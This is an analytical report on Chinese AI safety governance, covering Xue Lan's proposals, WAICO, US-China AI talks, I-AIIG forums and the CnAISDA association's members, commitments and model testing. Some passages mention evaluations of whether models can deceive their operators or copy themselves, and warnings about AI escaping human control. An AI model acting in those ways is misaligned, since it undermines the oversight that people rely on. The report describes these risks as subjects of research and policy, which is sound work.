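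Xue proposes a division of labour. The UN, which represents the most countries, would focus on helping them build their AI capabilities. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and national research institutes would handle technical standards, and the major powers would discuss the most sensitive subjects in pairs or small groups. I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) reports his earlier call to make national approaches interoperable.

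The most original part of the essay is about what Xue calls "interface rules" between these levels. These would determine, for example, how the UN recognises an ISO standard for testing models, or how an agreement between major powers becomes a rule for everyone. Xue warns that without such rules, a division of labour will only make the fragmentation worse.

He asks these questions without answering them, but the second has a useful precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests among themselves, then opened it to other countries. The United States and China could likewise agree on what counts as a serious loss of control. A standards body could make their definition testable, and the UN could invite its members to adopt it. Many governments might still resent a rule two powers had written without them.

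The essay is more partisan than Xue's remarks to Sanders. He accuses the United States of using the language of governance to disguise a technological blockade, and presents China as supplying safety that is otherwise lacking. He does not mention weaknesses in China's own system. He was writing in state media for Chinese readers, which probably explains much of the difference, but an American official who read both texts might wonder which better reflects his views.

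### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Xue's plan gives a large role to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. Xue wrote in October that eight more had joined. Most of the founders are developing countries, and there is no sign that the United States is a member.

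The United States has been recruiting members for its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. According to Tanner and colleagues, it had 24 signatories after its June summit, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Pax Silica deals with supply chains rather than the safety of models, so it does not compete directly with WAICO, but the two memberships give some idea of how the world is dividing.

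In his July interview Xue said it was "a complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN. He said the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy, while WAICO would help turn ideas into action. This is also Beijing's position. Tanner and colleagues, however, see a Chinese ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". WAICO is too new for its record to show which view is right.

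Xue wants WAICO to begin with mutual recognition of evaluations. A laboratory in one country would test a model by an agreed method, and other countries would accept the result without repeating the test. They would have to trust the laboratory and know that the developer had released the version it tested. Small countries that cannot afford their own tests would benefit. Companies would too, since one test could open many markets. Chinese companies would probably gain the most because they are likely to be the main suppliers to WAICO's members.

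The arrangement would do less about extreme risks. If China is the only member that builds frontier models, mutual recognition will mostly mean that other members accept Chinese tests of Chinese models. Xue thinks this subject is widely agreed on and not too politically sensitive, which seems optimistic, because accepting a test means trusting the tester. He also assigns mutual recognition to WAICO in one part of the essay and to ISO and research institutes in another, but his plan lacks the interface rule it needs to explain how they would share the work.

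Xue suggests that WAICO's first working groups deal with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control, but its members may have other priorities. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, and most other groups ranked safety first. Xue's second early project for WAICO, large-scale training in the use of open-source models, would suit those governments. However, it is in tension with his fears about misuse, because open-source developers publish their models' weights. He does not say whether a model could become too dangerous to publish.

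### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Cooperation on the most dangerous AI systems depends heavily on the United States and China, which WAICO has not brought together. The two governments held one round of official AI talks under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China's commerce ministry said the first exchange took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

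Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. In his October essay, written before this summit, Xue predicted that a system for reporting frontier risks would come first. He was right about the subject, but that is not evidence that he influenced the agreement.

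By November Bessent was promoting the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he told an audience in New York he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xue had asked for something close to this in April. But after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent still said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week.

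Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This may be the most substantial result so far, but it rests on his account. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement.

The incident channel still lacks public rules. In October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss on AI in November"). Citing people involved in the Chinese negotiations, it said the two sides had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,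 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the separate round of talks due in November took place. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been technical conversations but he had nothing to announce. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") (2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

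## The annual forum and the China AI Safety and Development Association

I-AIIG promotes international cooperation mainly by holding meetings, chiefly the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, an annual conference that began in 2020. Its theme in 2024 was "International Cooperation on AI Governance". According to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024* (2024), the organisers wanted academics, regulators and industry leaders to discuss an international framework for high-risk uses of AI. The Forum has also dealt with extreme risks. IAPS reported in October 2024 that the most recent Forum had included a separate event on the safety of advanced AI.

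By 2025 the Forum had moved abroad, to the University of Melbourne. Tsinghua and Melbourne hosted it with the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, under the theme "Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits?" According to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025), the two-day event had one plenary session and seven panels. Nearly 100 experts came from China, Australia, Singapore, the United States, Britain and New Zealand, and Microsoft, Google and China Telecom sent representatives.

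The Forum probably took place in August 2025. The institute's account gives the opening date as Wednesday 27 November, but 27 November 2025 was a Thursday, and the account is dated 10 November. August was the only month that year when the 27th was a Wednesday.

Xue chaired the plenary. Stuart Russell, who sits on the institute's academic committee, said there that today's models are black boxes that are becoming harder to predict and verify. He feared an accident on the scale of Chernobyl if companies kept deploying systems they did not fully understand. He said governments could regulate AI as a product, supervise high-risk systems as they do medicines and nuclear power, or press for AI to be redesigned so that people could verify its behaviour. Supervising AI like medicines would be much stricter than Xue's agile governance, because a drug company has to show that its product is safe before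 selling it.

Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, said that developers warn of existential risks while pushing ahead, and that companies welcome regulation in public but often resist concrete proposals. The resistance he described could undermine agile governance, which depends on companies' cooperation. He compared good governance to seat-belt laws, which make high speeds safer, much as Xue compared it to traffic law. Jeannie Paterson, of the University of Melbourne, wanted more attention paid to present harms, such as AI's effects on jobs and on young people's mental health.

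I-AIIG publishes outcome reports on its Forums, and its *Outcome Report* (2026) on Melbourne appeared in February 2026. The institute's earlier account of the meeting mentions no joint statement, agreed standard or new commitment by a government or company, only that discussions will continue, including on the foundations for an "internationally trusted AI safety baseline". The more tangible result is probably working relationships. For example, the rector of the United Nations University spoke in Melbourne, and in April 2026 his university opened its centre at I-AIIG, though the two institutions may already have been planning this.

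There is no sign so far of a 2026 Forum, but the institute has held other events. In Geneva, besides its side event at the UN dialogue, it ran an event on implementing a UN regulation for self-driving vehicles. This was part of the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital development held on 6–10 July, according to IISD (2026).

On 18 July I-AIIG held its fourth annual forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. More than 300 people attended, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Xue presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries, which scores development and governance together, much as the institute had proposed eight months earlier. According to the draft, development was outpacing governance in many countries. Three of the index's six dimensions concern governance, including regulatory capacity, but none specifically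 covers the safety of a country's models.

### How CnAISDA arose

CnAISDA grew out of China's absence from the international network of AI safety institutes. China had signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but it was not among the governments that agreed to build the network at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with nine countries and the European Union as members. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings.

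DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives three possible reasons. China's bureaucracy may have been slow to create a new kind of institution, the organisers may have preferred "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

Meanwhile, interest was growing inside China. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark brought up a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not specify the risks or mention an institute.

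According to Singer and colleagues, several groups then competed for the role. Zeng Yi, who later appeared on the Sanders panel with Xue, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and he went on to lead an AI safety institute for the city of Beijing. A similar body opened in Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national institute.

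The government could avoid choosing one of the rival institutions by backing a network of existing ones. Canada, France and India had organised their own institutes this way. But neither the new Beijing institute nor the new Shanghai one became a founding member of CnAISDA, although Zeng joined its leadership through another employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

CnAISDA debuted publicly on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. I-AIIG organised the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Xue chaired it and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent China in dealings with other such institutes, according to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). More than 60 experts took part, including Tegmark and people from the Carnegie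 Endowment, Brookings and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Members, name and launch proposals

CnAISDA has eight founding institutions:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
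- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

Tsinghua is the listed member, and I-AIIG takes part as one of its institutes rather than as a separate member. Tsinghua is also the centre of the network, which uses an address and telephone number at the university. CCID's membership is surprising because it had played little part in international AI policy. Like CAICT, it belongs to the industry ministry, and it coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

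The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the change of order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, and that "association" may avoid confusion with the international network of institutes. This is plausible, but the English name varied at first. I-AIIG's English report of the launch put development first in its headline and safety first in its closing paragraph.

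At the launch CnAISDA presented six proposals for international cooperation:

1. Build a global framework with the UN as the main forum, in which safety institutes discuss common risks and share good practice.
2. Work together against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
3. Reach scientific agreement on risks and red lines, give early warning of systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival, and spend more on safety research.
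4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research among scientists, companies and governments.
5. Set up international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks, and exchange technical tools.
6. Help developing countries to govern AI, for instance with platforms for testing models.

The proposal on catastrophic risks asks for "early warning thresholds" in the English text, but only for early warnings in the Chinese. Thresholds would require people to decide in advance how dangerous a system must be to set off an alarm.

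The proposal for a global framework also calls for the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This would be very hard with models whose weights anyone can download, which include many leading Chinese models. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who became CnAISDA's main public advocate, defended such models in an article about the launch. She conceded that they might be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Openness helps with accidental flaws, but it helps much less once someone has a copy of a model that can help make a weapon.

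### How it compares with Britain's institute

Singer and two colleagues published the first detailed study of CnAISDA in June 2025, comparing the association with the British institute. They found no sign that CnAISDA had staff, research teams or a budget of its own. They reported no change four months later in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The figures below are from 2025.

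| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Network of existing institutions with government support | New government organisation |
| Mandate | Represent China in dealings with other institutes | Research and test frontier AI, and work with institutes abroad |
| Staff | None of its own | More than 100, full-time |
| Budget | None of its own | £50 million a year |
| Model testing | Left to its members | Tests for dangerous abilities, for example in biology and hacking |

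CnAISDA therefore acts as an AI safety institute mainly in its dealings with foreigners. It lacks the capacity to determine for itself whether a model is dangerous. Its members have some of that capacity, but each keeps its own staff, funds and priorities. Other countries have networks too, so the network structure is not the problem.

Government backing for CnAISDA became clearer in July 2025. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said at WAIC that the member institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". According to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, this was the first public confirmation by an official. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the planning agency might be the sponsor. Huo's appearance fits that guess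 but does not prove it.

### The companies' voluntary commitments

Huo was speaking at CnAISDA's first major event after Paris, a three-hour session on development and safety. It was the first main session at WAIC to focus explicitly on safety. Its most concrete product was a revised set of promises by Chinese AI companies. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, had signed the original set, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat and led the revision, which its members launched in CnAISDA's name.

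The text, in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), has seven commitments. Companies promise to:

1. appoint a head of AI safety and a team to manage risks throughout a model's life;
2. have specialists attack each model in tests before they release or update it;
3. protect training data and users' data;
4. secure the hardware and software on which their systems run;
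5. publish what their models can do, their limitations and their risks;
6. carry out frontier safety research and guard against misuse in high-risk settings;
7. take part in international exchanges on safety.

The 2025 revision added the promise on international exchanges and the wording on misuse. It dropped an earlier mention of AI agents and robots, and it does not define frontier risks or refer to loss of control. Each company sets its own "realistic" limits on risk, whereas the international commitments that some developers made in Seoul in 2024 require a company to name thresholds at which it must act. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the commitments in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. According to AI Frontiers, none of the three had fulfilled them by October 2025. Compliance was also uneven among developers elsewhere.

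Accounts of who signed the Chinese revision differ. Concordia AI found five additional companies on the official website (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE), which would bring the total to 22. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek did not sign the second round. Both could be right if the website combines the two rounds, since DeepSeek signed the first. If so, DeepSeek, one of China's most important developers, has not made the newer promises.

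The website also described 43 practices by which companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic and uninformative about individual firms. CAICT said it would put the framework into effect through disclosure and testing, and I-AIIG recommended something similar four months later. Until CAICT does this, a company's signature is little evidence that it follows the commitments.

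### Model testing by CnAISDA's members

I-AIIG co-hosted CnAISDA's next documented meeting, a closed workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Andrew Yao described a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated testing. He named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Xue spoke about measuring countries' AI capability, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scale for how well developed an organisation's safety work is.

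I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) says that CnAISDA will "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but it mentions no tests by CnAISDA itself and no joint tests with a foreign institute. There is still no good evidence that the association tests models.

The association's members test AI models. In July 2025 CAICT published safety ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT invited companies to register for another round in 2026, so a developer can decline. It has also published most of its results without naming the models, so they are of little use to someone deciding which model to trust.

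The Shanghai laboratory's work is closer to what the British institute does. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, along with an evaluation of 18 Chinese and foreign models. They looked for signs that the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceive their operators or copy themselves. The laboratory used testing software from the British institute. This work is probably the best technical basis for cooperation between CnAISDA's members and institutes abroad, because both sides can examine the same methods.

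The laboratory also builds frontier models, so it may end up judging its competitors. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. He is still optimistic about the Chinese system as a whole. He thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because China is dividing the work among specialised bodies, with Shanghai building the technical tools and Beijing deciding which risks matter. This division of labour can work, but somebody has to be responsible for stopping a dangerous release, and neither CnAISDA nor its members are known to have that power.

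### Representation abroad and influence at home

CnAISDA's record fits the view that it mainly represents China abroad. It launched in Paris, its website was only in English in 2025, and most of its documented work is meetings with foreigners. This role may be temporary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the intergovernmental organisation China was planning, now WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That has not happened yet, and CnAISDA held its Shanghai workshop two days after WAICO was founded. CnAISDA can also talk to safety institutes in countries that may never join WAICO, which deals with member governments.

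The US government made some of those contacts harder in March 2025, when it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a list that restricts American trade with the academy. Ordinary conversation remains legal, but a joint test might involve sharing technology, and American researchers might well prefer to avoid contact.

Singer and colleagues also see CnAISDA as a success for Chinese experts who take catastrophic risks seriously, because it gives them an official platform and because recognition abroad may make Chinese officials more willing to listen to them. China's leaders have begun to use similar language. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. At WAIC in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall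 loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

It is hard to credit CnAISDA with this change. The Party called for an AI safety supervision system seven months before the association existed. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, came from Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a founding member. Three months later he warned at WAIC that AI that controls its own training could go beyond human control, so the leadership may have heard this warning from him.

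Individual members have more obvious influence. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory chairs a working group that first met in March 2026, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. Both appear among CnAISDA's leaders. The group's other vice-chairs include a researcher from an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). At the first meeting, Zhou called for China to anticipate frontier risks. But he and Wei could have won these posts through their own institutions, without CnAISDA's help.

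Concern about loss of control is also far from widespread in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank, very likely CAICT, that acknowledges the danger but gives it medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term. Alvin Graylin, writing alongside Triolo after the 2026 conference, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that regulators still focus on controlling information. He thought proposals about misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry would be better received than proposals about loss of control. Xue and Yao have official support for discussing both risks with foreigners, but they have not yet persuaded regulators to require companies to test for either before release.
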